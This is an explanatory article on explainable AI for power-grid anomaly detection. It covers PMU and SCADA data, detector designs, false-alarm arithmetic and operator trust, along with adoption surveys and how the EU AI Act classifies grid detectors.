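# Explainable AI for anomaly detection in power grids and the accuracy-interpretability trade-off

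## How anomaly detectors watch a power grid

A power grid carries electricity from generators to customers through lines, transformers and switches, and the companies that run it measure it around the clock. An anomaly detector is a program that flags measurements or events that fall outside limits set by engineers or depart from patterns the program has learned from past data. Grid companies use detectors to find short circuits, failing equipment, bad measurements and cyber-attacks. Many newer detectors rely on machine learning, and the more elaborate ones raise alerts without giving reasons an engineer could check.

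Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods are meant to supply such reasons. Much of the work on them assumes a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, in which the models that detect the most anomalies are the hardest for people to understand. *Explainable AI for harmonic fingerprinting and voltage sag diagnosis* (Jopri, Sutikno and colleagues, 2026) reviews 108 studies of power-system diagnosis and presents the trade-off as a gap in trust that widens as neural networks get deeper.

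### Where the data come from

The control room's main source of data is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects grid measurements every few seconds and sends commands to equipment. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) is much faster. It samples the voltage and current waves, fits a sine wave to each, and reports its magnitude and angle (together, a phasor), along with the frequency and its rate of change. All PMUs timestamp their reports using a common clock, so engineers can line up readings from distant substations. Protective relays, which open a circuit breaker when they detect a short circuit, sample even faster, but the data is mostly used locally by the relays themselves.

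Most of the rates below come from *High-Resolution, Time-Synchronized Grid Monitoring Devices* (Silverstein and Follum, 2020). SCADA intervals vary between companies. *High-Resolution, Time-Synchronized Grid Monitoring Devices* gives 4 to 6 seconds, while the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal transmission operator in the American Northwest, reports 2 to 4 seconds for its own system in *BPA leads the nation with its use of synchrophasor technology* (2016).

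| Source | What it records | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA | Voltages, power flows, breaker positions | Every 2 to 6 seconds |
| PMU | Phasors, frequency, rate of change of frequency | 30 to 60 reports a second |
| Disturbance recorder | Waveforms around a triggering event | Up to 24,000 samples a second |
| Protective relay | Current and voltage at a breaker | Up to a million samples a second |
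| Smart meter | Customers' consumption | Every 15 minutes to an hour |
| Control-network logs | Traffic, logins, relay logs, intrusion warnings | As events occur |
| Inspection images | The visible condition of lines and equipment | Whenever a crew or drone takes them |

The measurement rate limits what a detector can find. The U.S. Department of Energy's *North American Synchrophasor Initiative (NASPI) Program Information* (2012) compares two recordings of one event. In the 4-second SCADA data, the frequency never fell below 60.00 hertz, and the wobble looked like noise because only two units registered any change. The PMUs recorded a dip to 59.91 hertz and then about seven seconds of oscillation. ISO Newswire's *Synchrophasor technology data helping to ensure grid reliability* likewise shows abnormal power oscillations in New England that appeared in data from PMUs, which report 30 times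 a second there, but not in SCADA data.

During a short circuit, the wave is no longer a clean sine, so the phasor that a PMU fits to it is least accurate when engineers most want it. Some users told Silverstein and Follum that their PMUs' readings go flat after a fault.

### What can set off an alert

The classic cause of an anomaly is a short circuit, which engineers call a fault. Failing equipment is another cause, and often a less obvious one. Silverstein and Follum reproduce a recording of PMU data from a local distribution network that revealed a capacitor bank (equipment that supports the voltage) was not switching properly. Sometimes the grid is working normally but the data is wrong, because a sensor has drifted or someone has entered a bad value. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a review by the Texas grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas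 (ERCOT), attributes most of the price anomalies in the state's electricity market to erroneous inputs to the program that dispatches generators.

*Cyber-Physical Anomaly Detection in IoT-Enabled Smart Grids Using Machine Learning* (Alihodžić, Tuba and Tuba, 2026) describes false data injection attacks, in which an attacker alters measurements before they reach the control centre and, if careful, picks values that still look physically plausible. Such values can pass the usual check, which relies on state estimation, the calculation that finds the grid state that best fits all measurements. Attackers can also target equipment by sending a command that opens a healthy breaker, or by changing a relay's settings so that a breaker stays closed during a real fault. Control room staff need to distinguish attacks from natural disturbances because a disturbance needs an electrical response, whereas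 an attack needs an electrical and a cybersecurity response at once.

Other events need no response. Operators routinely switch capacitor banks and lines in and out, which can make the voltage angle jump. Because frequency is the rate at which the angle changes, a PMU turns a small jump in angle into a large apparent swing in frequency, and an even larger one in the rate of change of frequency. For example, if the angle jumps 10 degrees between two reports 1/30 of a second apart, the jump looks, before any filtering, like a frequency shift of (10/360) × 30, or about 0.83 hertz, even though no generator has changed speed. That is roughly nine times the dip in the Department of Energy's recording of a real disturbance.

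### From measurement to alert

Hu and Cheng (2025), in *Generative Modeling and Decision Fusion for Unknown Event Detection and Classification*, built a detector for PMU data whose steps are typical enough to serve as an example. It cuts the stream from each PMU into overlapping 5-second windows, starting a new one every second. It keeps six signals: the voltage magnitude on each of the line's three phases, the current magnitude, the frequency, and the frequency's rate of change. If the PMU reports 30 times a second, each window is a table with 150 rows and six columns.

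The program then normalises the readings. It divides each voltage by the rated voltage at that point, then subtracts the average from the voltage, current and frequency readings, so that readings from high-voltage and low-voltage sites all scatter around zero. Subtracting the average also makes a voltage that stays low for the whole averaging period look like a healthy one. Many detectors also compute features at this stage, which are summary quantities such as the depth of a dip. Hu and Cheng skip this step and feed the whole window to a neural network.

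They trained the network on normal operation only. One part of it squeezes the window into a short list of numbers, and a second part rebuilds the window from the list. A third part, the discriminator, scores how unlike a real window the rebuilt one is. Because training covered only normal windows, the network rebuilds normal ones well and unusual ones badly. Each window therefore yields two errors, one for the rebuilding (e_recon) and one from the discriminator (e_D), and the program flags the window when

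λ_recon · e_recon + λ_D · e_D > η

Here the left side is the anomaly score, the two λ values are weights, and η is the threshold. For example, if both weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.025, errors of 0.018 and 0.012 give a score of 0.030, so the program flags the window. Hu and Cheng needed labelled events to choose the threshold, though not for training. They tried a range of thresholds and got their best accuracy, 97.30%, near 0.025; higher settings missed more events.

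One minute of data gives 56 overlapping windows per PMU. To decide whether to raise an alert, the program arranges the flags in a grid with a row for each PMU and a column for each window. It finds the longest unbroken run of flags in each row, marks that PMU only if the run is long enough, and takes a majority vote across PMUs. A single noisy window therefore cannot raise an alert, but a brief disturbance that reaches only one PMU may not raise one either. In Hu and Cheng's own comparison, the network also did worse than a much simpler method on patterns confined to one channel. The engineer receives a time and a set of PMUs, but the alert does not identify which of the six signals was responsible because the score pools them all.

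### Families of detectors

The simplest detectors compare a reading with a fixed limit. Disturbance recorders work this way. *PRC-028-1*, a North American reliability standard, requires triggers for conditions such as overvoltage and overfrequency, with fault recordings of at least 64 samples per cycle (3,840 a second on a 60-hertz grid). Fixed limits are easy to understand, but someone has to anticipate a problem before setting a limit for it. In August 2016, during the Blue Cut wildfire in California, about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation disconnected or briefly stopped feeding the grid. Silverstein and Follum recount that no one had set a trigger for this because no one had known it could happen, and that some recorders caught the related faults without fully recording the disconnections. Hand-written rules can also be slow to reveal errors. ERCOT checks its market prices with a rule-based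 model and admits that some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. It is developing a replacement that partly uses machine learning.

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. A decision tree is a flowchart of if-then questions about the measurements that ends in a classification, and a random forest combines the results of many such trees, each built on a different part of the data. These models do well on events like those in their training set but cannot recognise other types. Hu and Cheng trained a classifier that got 98.1% of cases right when the test contained only familiar event types. When they added one unfamiliar type, accuracy fell to 81.9% because the classifier assigned those events to familiar types. Labelled events are also scarce. Hu and Cheng cite one earlier study with 32 of them and another with 57.

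Autoencoders don't need labelled training events. An autoencoder is the squeeze-and-rebuild network described above, without the discriminator. Its score is the reconstruction error, which accumulates the residuals, or gaps between the measured values and those the model expects. It can flag an event that nobody has seen before, but an alert means only that the data is unlike the training data. A harmless switching sequence missing from the training data can therefore trigger an alert just as an attack can. For this reason, Hu and Cheng ran their network alongside a classifier. If the network flags a window that the classifier can't match to a known event, the system reports an unknown event. On the test with the unfamiliar type, this and the run-counting step raised accuracy from 81.89% to 93.98%.

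One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal data and flag whatever falls outside it. Hu and Cheng tried this in place of their threshold. They plotted each normal window as a point, with its two errors as coordinates, and enclosed the points in a convex hull, the tightest outline without dents. Accuracy rose to 99.30%. Density methods measure how crowded a point's surroundings are. A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as several overlapping bell curves, and a reading that is improbable under all of them is suspect. DBSCAN, another density method, groups points that lie close together and treats isolated points as outliers. ERCOT suggests it for finding energy theft in consumption data.

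Graph neural networks use the grid's layout as well as its readings. Buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet) are the nodes of a graph, and lines and transformers are its edges. Each bus starts with a list of numbers, such as its voltage and angle. At every step, the network updates this list using messages from the neighbouring buses, so after three steps a bus's numbers reflect conditions up to three lines away. This suits the detection of faults, whose effects spread along the lines, and of false data, which may look normal alone but be inconsistent with neighbouring readings. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, surveyed 792 papers on such methods and cite good results on standard test grids, including the detection of false data on systems of 14, 118 and 300 buses. However, capturing long-range effects on a transmission grid may take up to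 13 steps, and over many steps the buses' numbers tend to become alike. Labelled real faults are also scarce here. No more than about 3% of the papers in any year dealt with explainability.

### Recall, precision and false-positive rate

Sort a detector's verdicts into four counts: events it flags (true positives, TP), events it misses (false negatives, FN), normal cases it flags (false positives, FP) and normal cases it leaves alone (true negatives, TN). Then:

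- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of true events that the detector flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are true events.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead when one class dominates. Alihodžić and colleagues compared how well classifiers told attacks from natural events in 78,377 samples from a laboratory testbed with two generators and two lines. Attacks made up 71% of the samples, so labeling every sample an attack would be 71% accurate. Logistic regression, which classifies using a weighted sum of the inputs, was only 59% accurate.

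The best baseline, a relative of the random forest called Extra Trees, reached a recall of 0.975 and a precision of 0.932 using PMU and relay measurements without the network logs. But its balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of natural events it classified correctly, was only 0.900. This implies a false-positive rate of about 17.5%, the share of natural events it labelled as attacks. Precision stayed high because attacks outnumbered natural events by more than two to one in the test, which would not happen in a working grid.

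Precision can also be higher than recall. When Hu and Cheng's combined system classified an event as an unknown type, it was right 97.1% of the time, but it detected only 66.7% of such events.

### What counts as an explanation

An interpretable model has a structure, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, that a person can read as the reason for its output. In a black-box model, a person cannot in practice follow the path from input to output. A random forest with hundreds of trees is a black box because nobody can follow all the trees at once, even though each one is readable. A readable last step does not make the whole model interpretable. Hu and Cheng call their threshold rule interpretable, and a person can easily see that a score has passed a limit, but the score itself comes from a neural network.

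The usual remedy for black-box models is a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method accounts for the output after the model has produced it. The explanation can be global, describing the model as a whole, or local, describing one alert. Alihodžić and colleagues want both a ranking of the measurements that matter most across the dataset and a reason why the model classified a particular event as an attack.

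Jopri and colleagues sketch how a local explanation would reach an operator after a voltage sag, a short drop in voltage. A neural network classifies the normalised waveforms, and a separate method then estimates how much each input contributed. In their example, the rate of change of frequency contributes most, followed by voltage magnitude and harmonic distortion (distortion of the wave's sine shape), and the system turns that ranking into a message for the operator to review. A global explanation of the same network might well rank voltage first, because voltage is the deciding input for most sags, and an engineer with only that ranking would check the wrong signal for this one.

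## Why operators distrust unexplained alerts

Operators distrust alerts from machine-learning detectors partly because the alerts lack explanations. An older reason is that most alerts turn out to be false, which can happen when true events are rare, even with a detector that does very well in tests.

### Rare events and false alarms

A hypothetical detector scores 100,000 windows a day, ten of which contain a true event. (Hu and Cheng's detector, which starts a new window every second, would score 86,400 a day for a single PMU.) With a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detector flags on average 9.9 of the ten events and about 500 of the 99,990 normal windows. The operator receives about 510 alerts, of which about 10 are true. Precision is just under 2%, so an operator who dismissed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time.

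In general, if p is the share of windows that contain a true event, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is 0.0001, so the second term in the denominator is about 50 times as large as the first. Raising recall to 100% would therefore leave precision at about 2%. To make half the alerts true, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.01%, a fiftieth of its original value.

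The problem disappears in a test set full of attacks, which helped the best baseline of Alihodžić and colleagues reach a precision of 0.932. Suppose a grid company used the same classifier for a year with 1,000 natural disturbances and 5 attacks (again, invented numbers). With the same recall and false-positive rate, the classifier would catch nearly all the attacks but also label about 175 disturbances as attacks, so its precision would be less than 3%.

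### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual limits on control-room alarms come from EEMUA 191, a guide by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and two standards, the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, draws on all three. It gives a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console and rates more than two in ten minutes as poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess an alarm, act on it and see the readings recover before taking on the next. More than ten alarms in ten minutes counts as a flood, and a control room should be in flood less than 1% of the time.

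Summaries of the documents differ slightly. According to IChemE (2021), one alarm every ten minutes is acceptable under IEC 62682, whereas the EEMUA 191 target is fewer than one. Emerson, which sells control systems, interprets all three documents as setting the most an operator can manage at 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes. Slides from a 2018 conference of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's grid reliability standards, give the same figure and add a ceiling of 300 alarms a day.

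| | Alarms per 10 minutes | Alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Target (IChemE Safety Centre) | 1 | 144 |
| Most an operator can manage (Emerson, NERC) | 2 | 288 |
| The illustrative detector | 3.5 | 510 |

These limits are rules of thumb that, according to Emerson, come largely from the practical experience of the companies on the committees. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that industries other than large process plants will need to adjust them. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) is the fourth edition of the first guide, and the figures above come from earlier editions. But the illustrative detector far exceeds even the looser limit. At ten minutes each, its 510 daily alerts would take 85 hours of work, enough to keep three or four people busy around the clock.

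Operators have stopped responding to alarms that arrived less often than that. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes the 1998 explosions at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two people and injured eight. Investigators found that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident.

In many grid control rooms, a detector's alerts would join a list of alarms that is already too long. At FirstEnergy (2017), an American utility, non-critical communication problems, other communication problems and voltage made up 54% of alarms. The company concluded that it was asking operators to "decide which alarms to ignore" when it should have been sending them only alarms they could act on.

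### Checking an alert that gives no reasons

The NERC conference slides break the response to an alarm into seven steps. The operator reads the alarm, acknowledges it, finds the right screen, decides whether the alarm is real, works out what to do, does it, and watches the result. These steps take at least a few minutes. An explanation could help with the middle steps, where the operator finds and judges the relevant data.

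If an alert from Hu and Cheng's detector covers four PMUs, the operator has 24 signals to look through. If the alert also showed that the current at one PMU accounted for most of the score, the operator could start there.

An unexplained alert also gives the operator no obvious next step. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, requires every alarm to be useful and relevant and to have a defined response (*Why is alarm management an issue?*). A response can be defined for "Voltage above limit at this substation" but not for "This window is unlike the training data", because the cause could be a routine switching operation, a drifting sensor or a cyber-attack, and each calls for a different response. The operator has to diagnose the problem before responding to it.

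Operators rely on some calculations that nobody in the control room follows, such as state estimation. But state estimation produces a residual for every measurement, which gives the operator something specific to check. Say a meter at one end of a line reads 400 megawatts while the estimate is 350, and the meter at the other end agrees with the estimate. The operator has good reason to suspect the first meter and can send someone to test it. Small residuals don't prove that the data is sound, because a careful attacker can keep them small.

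A state-estimation residual is the gap between a measurement and a value consistent with the laws of electric circuits, so an engineer who knows circuit theory can challenge it. Developers could also display an autoencoder's residuals, but these are gaps between measurements and the values the network learned to reconstruct. To challenge them, the engineer would need to know what was in the training data.

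In its 2025 review, ERCOT says that power-system experts work from their own knowledge and experience, and may hesitate to accept a recommendation from a model whose reasoning they can't follow, especially when reliability is at stake. ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt machine learning partly because of problems with interpretability and explainability. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but as a grid operator, ERCOT is well placed to judge its own situation.

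### Answering for a decision

An operator who opens a breaker because of an alert may cut off customers and will have to explain why. The operator will also have to explain ignoring an alert that turns out to be correct. If the alert came without a reason, the operator has little to justify either decision.

In *The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, a talk at an AI conference, ERCOT staff members Tirupati and Fu (2025) say that ERCOT's applications must be reliable, reproducible, interpretable, trustworthy and traceable. They present these as requirements for grid and market applications in general, which at ERCOT include SCADA, state estimation and the program that sets real-time prices. Their reasons include keeping the power on, regulatory compliance, legal disputes, financial implications, data retention and risk management. ERCOT runs a wholesale market, so a mistake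 in its software can change what generators earn and what buyers pay, and either side may want an explanation.

Of the five properties, only interpretability directly requires a reason that a person can read. A company can make a neural network's alerts reproducible by storing the trained network and the exact software version, and traceable by logging every input and output. It could then show a regulator which alert the operator received, when it arrived and what data went into it, and could rerun the network to get the same score. However, nobody could explain why those readings produced that score. Good records would settle many disputes over who knew what, but they would not help an operator defend the decision to believe the alert.

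### What grid companies have adopted

The broadest evidence on adoption comes from CIGRE, an international association of power-system engineers. Its paper *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* describes a working group's survey of 109 people from 26 countries, 58 of them from system operators, conducted between late 2022 and early 2023. In a separate questionnaire, the group asked five system operators and one vendor how machine learning could improve their existing processes. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* (Cremer, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) appears to report results from the same survey. Respondents said whether machine learning was already in use for each of eight purposes, or how high a priority it was. Five of the eight purposes are shown below.

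| Purpose | Already in use | Medium or high priority | Low priority or not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand and local generation | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Risk assessment | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| Grid monitoring | 8% | 65% | 27% |
| Market management | 7% | 57% | 36% |
| Unplanned emergencies | 5% | 60% | 35% |

Six times as many respondents reported using machine learning for forecasting as for grid monitoring, the category closest to anomaly detection. About two-thirds gave monitoring a medium or high priority, so lack of interest wasn't the obstacle. Use across the industry may have been even lower than the survey suggests, because Cremer and colleagues surveyed people who already used or developed machine learning for grids, and about a quarter of them were academics. The answers are also more than three years old.

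ERCOT's tools in early 2025 only partly fit the pattern. Tirupati and Fu listed two in operation, one that detects cybersecurity threats and another that forecasts the charge in batteries and the demand from large flexible loads (big customers that can change their consumption quickly). A search tool and the replacement for ERCOT's rule-based price checks were still in development. The cybersecurity tool shows that a grid operator will run a machine-learning detector, but the people who act on cybersecurity alerts may not be the ones who operate the grid.

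In Britain, National Grid tested analytics on its alarms and network events in a project with a budget of about £500,000. The team built the most successful techniques into a prototype dashboard, which used data from National Grid's systems but had no live interfaces to them. Such a tool could reduce the number of alarms that operators have to read, and CIGRE's working group chose alarm management as one of its five main uses for machine learning. Control rooms may therefore first use machine learning to reduce alarms rather than add to them.

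System operators often write about trust in AI. A brief published by the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) advises them to consider how best to build trust in AI tools, so that people will use them and the business will benefit. But when organisations list the practical barriers to adoption, a lack of explanations is often far from the top. In Cremer and colleagues' survey, 65% of respondents named poor data or missing links between data sources as a barrier. About 40% had trouble connecting new software to old systems, and the same share had trouble standardising access to data.

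In its review, ERCOT attributes slow adoption partly to poor explainability, but it leaves explainability out of its table of eight barriers to machine learning. The table lists organisational priorities, cost, data, building and tuning models, staff training, limits on cloud computing, infrastructure and security. ERCOT says that fixing its incomplete and inconsistent data should come first. The two passages could both be right if poor data stops many projects before they reach the control room, where the lack of an explanation would begin to matter.

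### Causes that explanations would not cure

The alarms that FirstEnergy's operators had to ignore were easy to understand. A fixed-limit voltage alarm means that the voltage crossed the limit, so if operators stop believing alarms like that, a lack of explanation can't be the cause. The IChemE Safety Centre attributes the distrust to the alarm rate, warning that too many alarms in normal operation will lead operators to doubt whether all of them are valid and to get into the habit of ignoring them. The Energy Institute quotes a standard process safety handbook, which similarly says that an alarm system with too many alarms loses credibility and that operators may even disable the devices that produce them.

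Users can learn how far to trust a forecast without knowing how it works, because they can check a forecast for two hours ahead two hours later. ERCOT's forecasting tool averages the results of seven kinds of model, including random forests and several types of boosted trees, and adds a neural network for some extreme weather. Nobody could work out the reason for a forecast from that combination, yet ERCOT uses it. Tirupati and Fu propose explaining the tool's forecasts by showing how weather, time of day or prices affect them, but the tool was already in operation when they proposed this. Forecasting may also have spread faster because past demand and weather supply plenty of training data, and because a poor forecast is usually easier to correct than a wrongly opened breaker.

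Some remedies for false alarms don't involve explanations. FirstEnergy estimated how far its daily alarm count would fall if it removed messages reporting a return to normal, dealt with its most frequent alarms, and eliminated chattering, where an alarm switches on and off repeatedly. A developer can do something similar for a machine-learning detector by grouping its flags. In Hu and Cheng's scheme, every moment falls in five overlapping windows, so one harmless switching operation can set off several flags in a row. If the 500 false flags in the illustrative case came in runs of five, and the program raised one alert per run, the operator would see 100 false alerts and about 10 true ones, which is within the target of 144 a day. Precision would rise from 2% to 9%, but ten out of eleven alerts would still be false.

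Weak validation is another cause of distrust. Cremer and colleagues describe how a model can perform worse in a control room than it did in development because the two environments differ. An operator who has seen this happen has good reason to doubt the next model. A trial on the company's own data, with the number of false alarms published, would help. Explanations matter less here, but Cremer and colleagues note that uneven accuracy is more worrying in a model that people can't interpret or that gives no estimate of its own uncertainty. If engineers could see that a detector was reacting to one capacitor bank's normal switching, they would know what to add to the training data.

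Explanations would not change the number of false alarms, but they might reduce the time needed to check each one. If a clear reason cut the average check from ten minutes to two, the 510 alerts in the illustrative case would take 17 hours a day instead of 85. Grouping the flags as well would leave 110 alerts, which would take less than four hours. A control room that had to choose would do better to start with grouping, which takes little effort and can't mislead anyone about what caused an alert. A convincing reason for a false alarm could encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

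It is hard to tell from a survey how much of an operator's reluctance to act on alerts comes from workload and how much from the lack of reasons, since tired and sceptical operators may both ignore the same alert. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which experts use a machine-learning assistant in a real-time grid simulation while carrying out contingency analysis (working out what would happen if a line or generator failed). The researchers then measure the experts' trust and workload separately and collect their feedback. Repeating such a trial with and without explanations, at both high and low alert rates, would show whether explanations or fewer alerts did more to make operators willing to act.

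The case for explaining alerts is strongest where events are rarest. People can learn to trust a forecasting tool from its record, and much the same is true of a detector of common equipment faults. But a detector of cyber-attacks may run for years without a true alert, so its operators see only false alarms and have no record of successes. Simulated attacks can provide some of the missing evidence, but the detector may behave differently in a real attack. Operators therefore have to judge an alert that might be real by its contents, and an unexplained alert contains little more than a time and location.

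## What laws and guidance require

Grid companies in the European Union and North America do not yet have to give their operators a reason with each alert. The EU's AI Act, which covers artificial intelligence in every industry, comes closest to requiring this. From 2 December 2027, it will require the makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that users can interpret the output. Some grid detectors will be high-risk, but the European Commission's draft guidance does not make clear which ones. The American guidance on explanations is voluntary.

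### When a detector counts as a safety component

The AI Act applies to systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. That includes a neural network, but probably not a voltage alarm with a limit set by an engineer. Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. *The AI Act in the electricity sector*, from the Florence School of Regulation, quotes the Commission's view that the vast majority of AI systems will face no regulatory requirements. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

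Under the Act's original definition, in Article 3(14), a component counted as a safety component if it fulfilled a safety function or if its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, calls these the purpose-based and consequence-based routes. The consequence-based route could cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. For example, a company might buy a transformer monitor only to save on maintenance, then rely on it so heavily that a missed warning could lead to a fire.

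The European Commission, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), interprets the term more narrowly. Another law firm, McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, reduces the draft to three conditions that must all hold:

- The system's intended use is as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
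- Its use concerns the management and operation of that infrastructure.
- A member state has designated the company using it as a critical entity under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive.

Under the last condition, the same detector could be high-risk at a national transmission operator and unregulated at a small local utility. A designated company doesn't have to tell its suppliers about its designation and can instead require high-risk compliance in its purchasing documents.

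A program that only raises alerts, without acting on the grid, can be a safety component. McCann FitzGerald lists six safety functions from the draft, including two that such a program can perform: detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, and detecting maintenance needs that could compromise the infrastructure if ignored.

The Commission acknowledges in the opening part of its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they will matter in practice because national regulators are expected to follow them.

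### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to Recital 7, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, Article 3(14) was changed because the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Now, a system has a safety function if its provider (the company that develops it or has it developed) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience don't count.

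The term "safety component" appears in both Article 6(1), which covers AI in regulated products such as lifts, and Annex III point 2. Recital 7 does not limit the new approach to either provision, although its last sentence deals only with products. Recitals help to interpret a law but impose no duties, so a provider has to check the amended article before relying on the recital. Recital 7 also focuses on purpose and does not mention the consequence-based route. A supplier that sells a detector purely to reduce maintenance costs now has a better case that the detector lacks a safety function, even if some operators use it to prevent accidents.

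The amendment also postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to plan on a further extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready.

A detector already in use by December 2027 will be exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Companies retrain detectors regularly, but retraining the same network on newer data may not count as a significant change. Replacing a random forest with a neural network probably would. A company could therefore keep an unexplained detector running for years if it doesn't significantly change the design. According to McCann FitzGerald, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing systems into line, so a state-owned grid company would need to know whether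 it counts as a public authority.

The amended Article 4 sets a milder duty that applies whether or not a detector is high-risk. Providers and deployers (the companies that use AI systems) must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. For a control room, that could mean teaching operators what a reconstruction error is and why most alerts about rare events are false.

The Florence School of Regulation expected the final classification guidelines by the end of 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published them by early December. The guidelines it published on 12 November, which Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) describes, cover a different part of the Act that deals with matters such as chatbots and deepfakes. The draft classification guidelines date from May, before the new definition took effect, so the Commission may have to revisit their examples.

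### Can the Commission's examples be told apart?

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page on its AI Act help desk, lists draft examples for electricity. Four of them concern detectors.

| What the system does | Draft classification | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns | High-risk | Not stated |
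| Detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check | Not high-risk | It only enriches the operator's decision-making |
| Warns the control centre of detected or impending outages and incidents | Not high-risk | It is one precaution among several, does not act by itself, and cannot cause an outage by giving a false warning |
| Monitors communication networks for cyber-attacks | Not high-risk | It serves only cybersecurity and is independent of the systems that control the grid |

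Suppose a detector finds a growing power oscillation between two regions and alerts the control centre, where an operator checks the trend and decides whether to reduce the flow on a line. The detector is high-risk because it supports a decision about grid stability. But it also fits two of the exclusions, because the operator checks the anomaly and the alert is an early warning of a possible outage.

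Human checking can't distinguish the examples, because a system that supports decisions also leaves them to a person. The type of decision can't distinguish them either, because the operator in the Commission's outage example responds to a warning by switching loads, and the Commission counts load distribution as a critical function.

The Commission's point about false warnings leaves out events that a detector misses, though the Commission considers these in its road-traffic examples. It classifies a system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges as high-risk because, if the system failed, a potential collapse could go unnoticed until too late. It adds that the bridges can be managed without the system, which it compares to an emergency button. Yet it excludes outage warnings from the high-risk category partly because they are "not essential for the safe operation of the system".

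One way to reconcile the examples is to ask whether anything else would catch the same danger. If an outage detector fails, relays still open breakers during a short circuit and fixed-limit alarms still sound. The bridge may have no such backup. To apply this test, a company would ask what would happen if its detector stopped working for a day. The detector would not be high-risk if other safeguards would catch everything it is meant to catch, but it probably would be if it were the only system that would reveal a dangerous oscillation because SCADA is too slow to show one. The Commission has not adopted this test, which would make the most useful detectors the most likely to face regulation, since detectors are most useful when they find what other safeguards miss.

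In another example, the Commission accepts that a faulty forecast of grid imbalances could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it leaves the forecasting system outside the high-risk category because the link is indirect. The same argument could exclude the anomaly detector that the Commission calls high-risk, because a detector's alert also has to pass through an operator before it affects anything.

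Cybersecurity monitoring is easier to recognise. The system in the example reads network traffic and alerts security staff. The exclusion may not cover classifiers that tell attacks from natural disturbances, like those of Alihodžić and colleagues, because they do not serve cybersecurity alone.

Before the draft appeared, Eurelectric (2025), which represents Europe's electricity industry, argued that the high-risk category should include only AI that directly affects safety components in electricity supply, and should exclude supportive or peripheral algorithms. In its view, a broad definition would add compliance work without improving safety. It warned that the documentation and logging requirements could make some projects uneconomic, delay new models, and force companies to shut down useful algorithms that they lack the resources to document.

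That last point carries some weight, because the grid becomes less safe if a company shuts down a detector that was catching failing transformers. However, Eurelectric's members would bear the costs of regulation, and its summary gives no figures for those costs. The argument is also strongest for detectors with a backup and applies less to a detector that operators depend on. By contrast, the Florence School of Regulation reports that some researchers and companies often consider the definition too narrow, because it could leave out uses such as managing customers' demand.

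### What a high-risk detector would have to provide

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its deployer to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

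The words "where applicable" could allow the provider of a neural network with no explanation method to argue that it has nothing to describe, but it would still have to show that operators can interpret the alerts. Accuracy figures alone would not be enough. If the instructions for the illustrative detector gave only its recall of 99%, an operator could reasonably assume that nearly every alert was true, when only about 2% would be. The operator would also need to know the expected precision at that site, or at least how often true events occur there.

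Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, override or disregard that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Neither article requires an interpretable model or a particular explanation method, such as feature attribution, which estimates how much each input contributed to the output.

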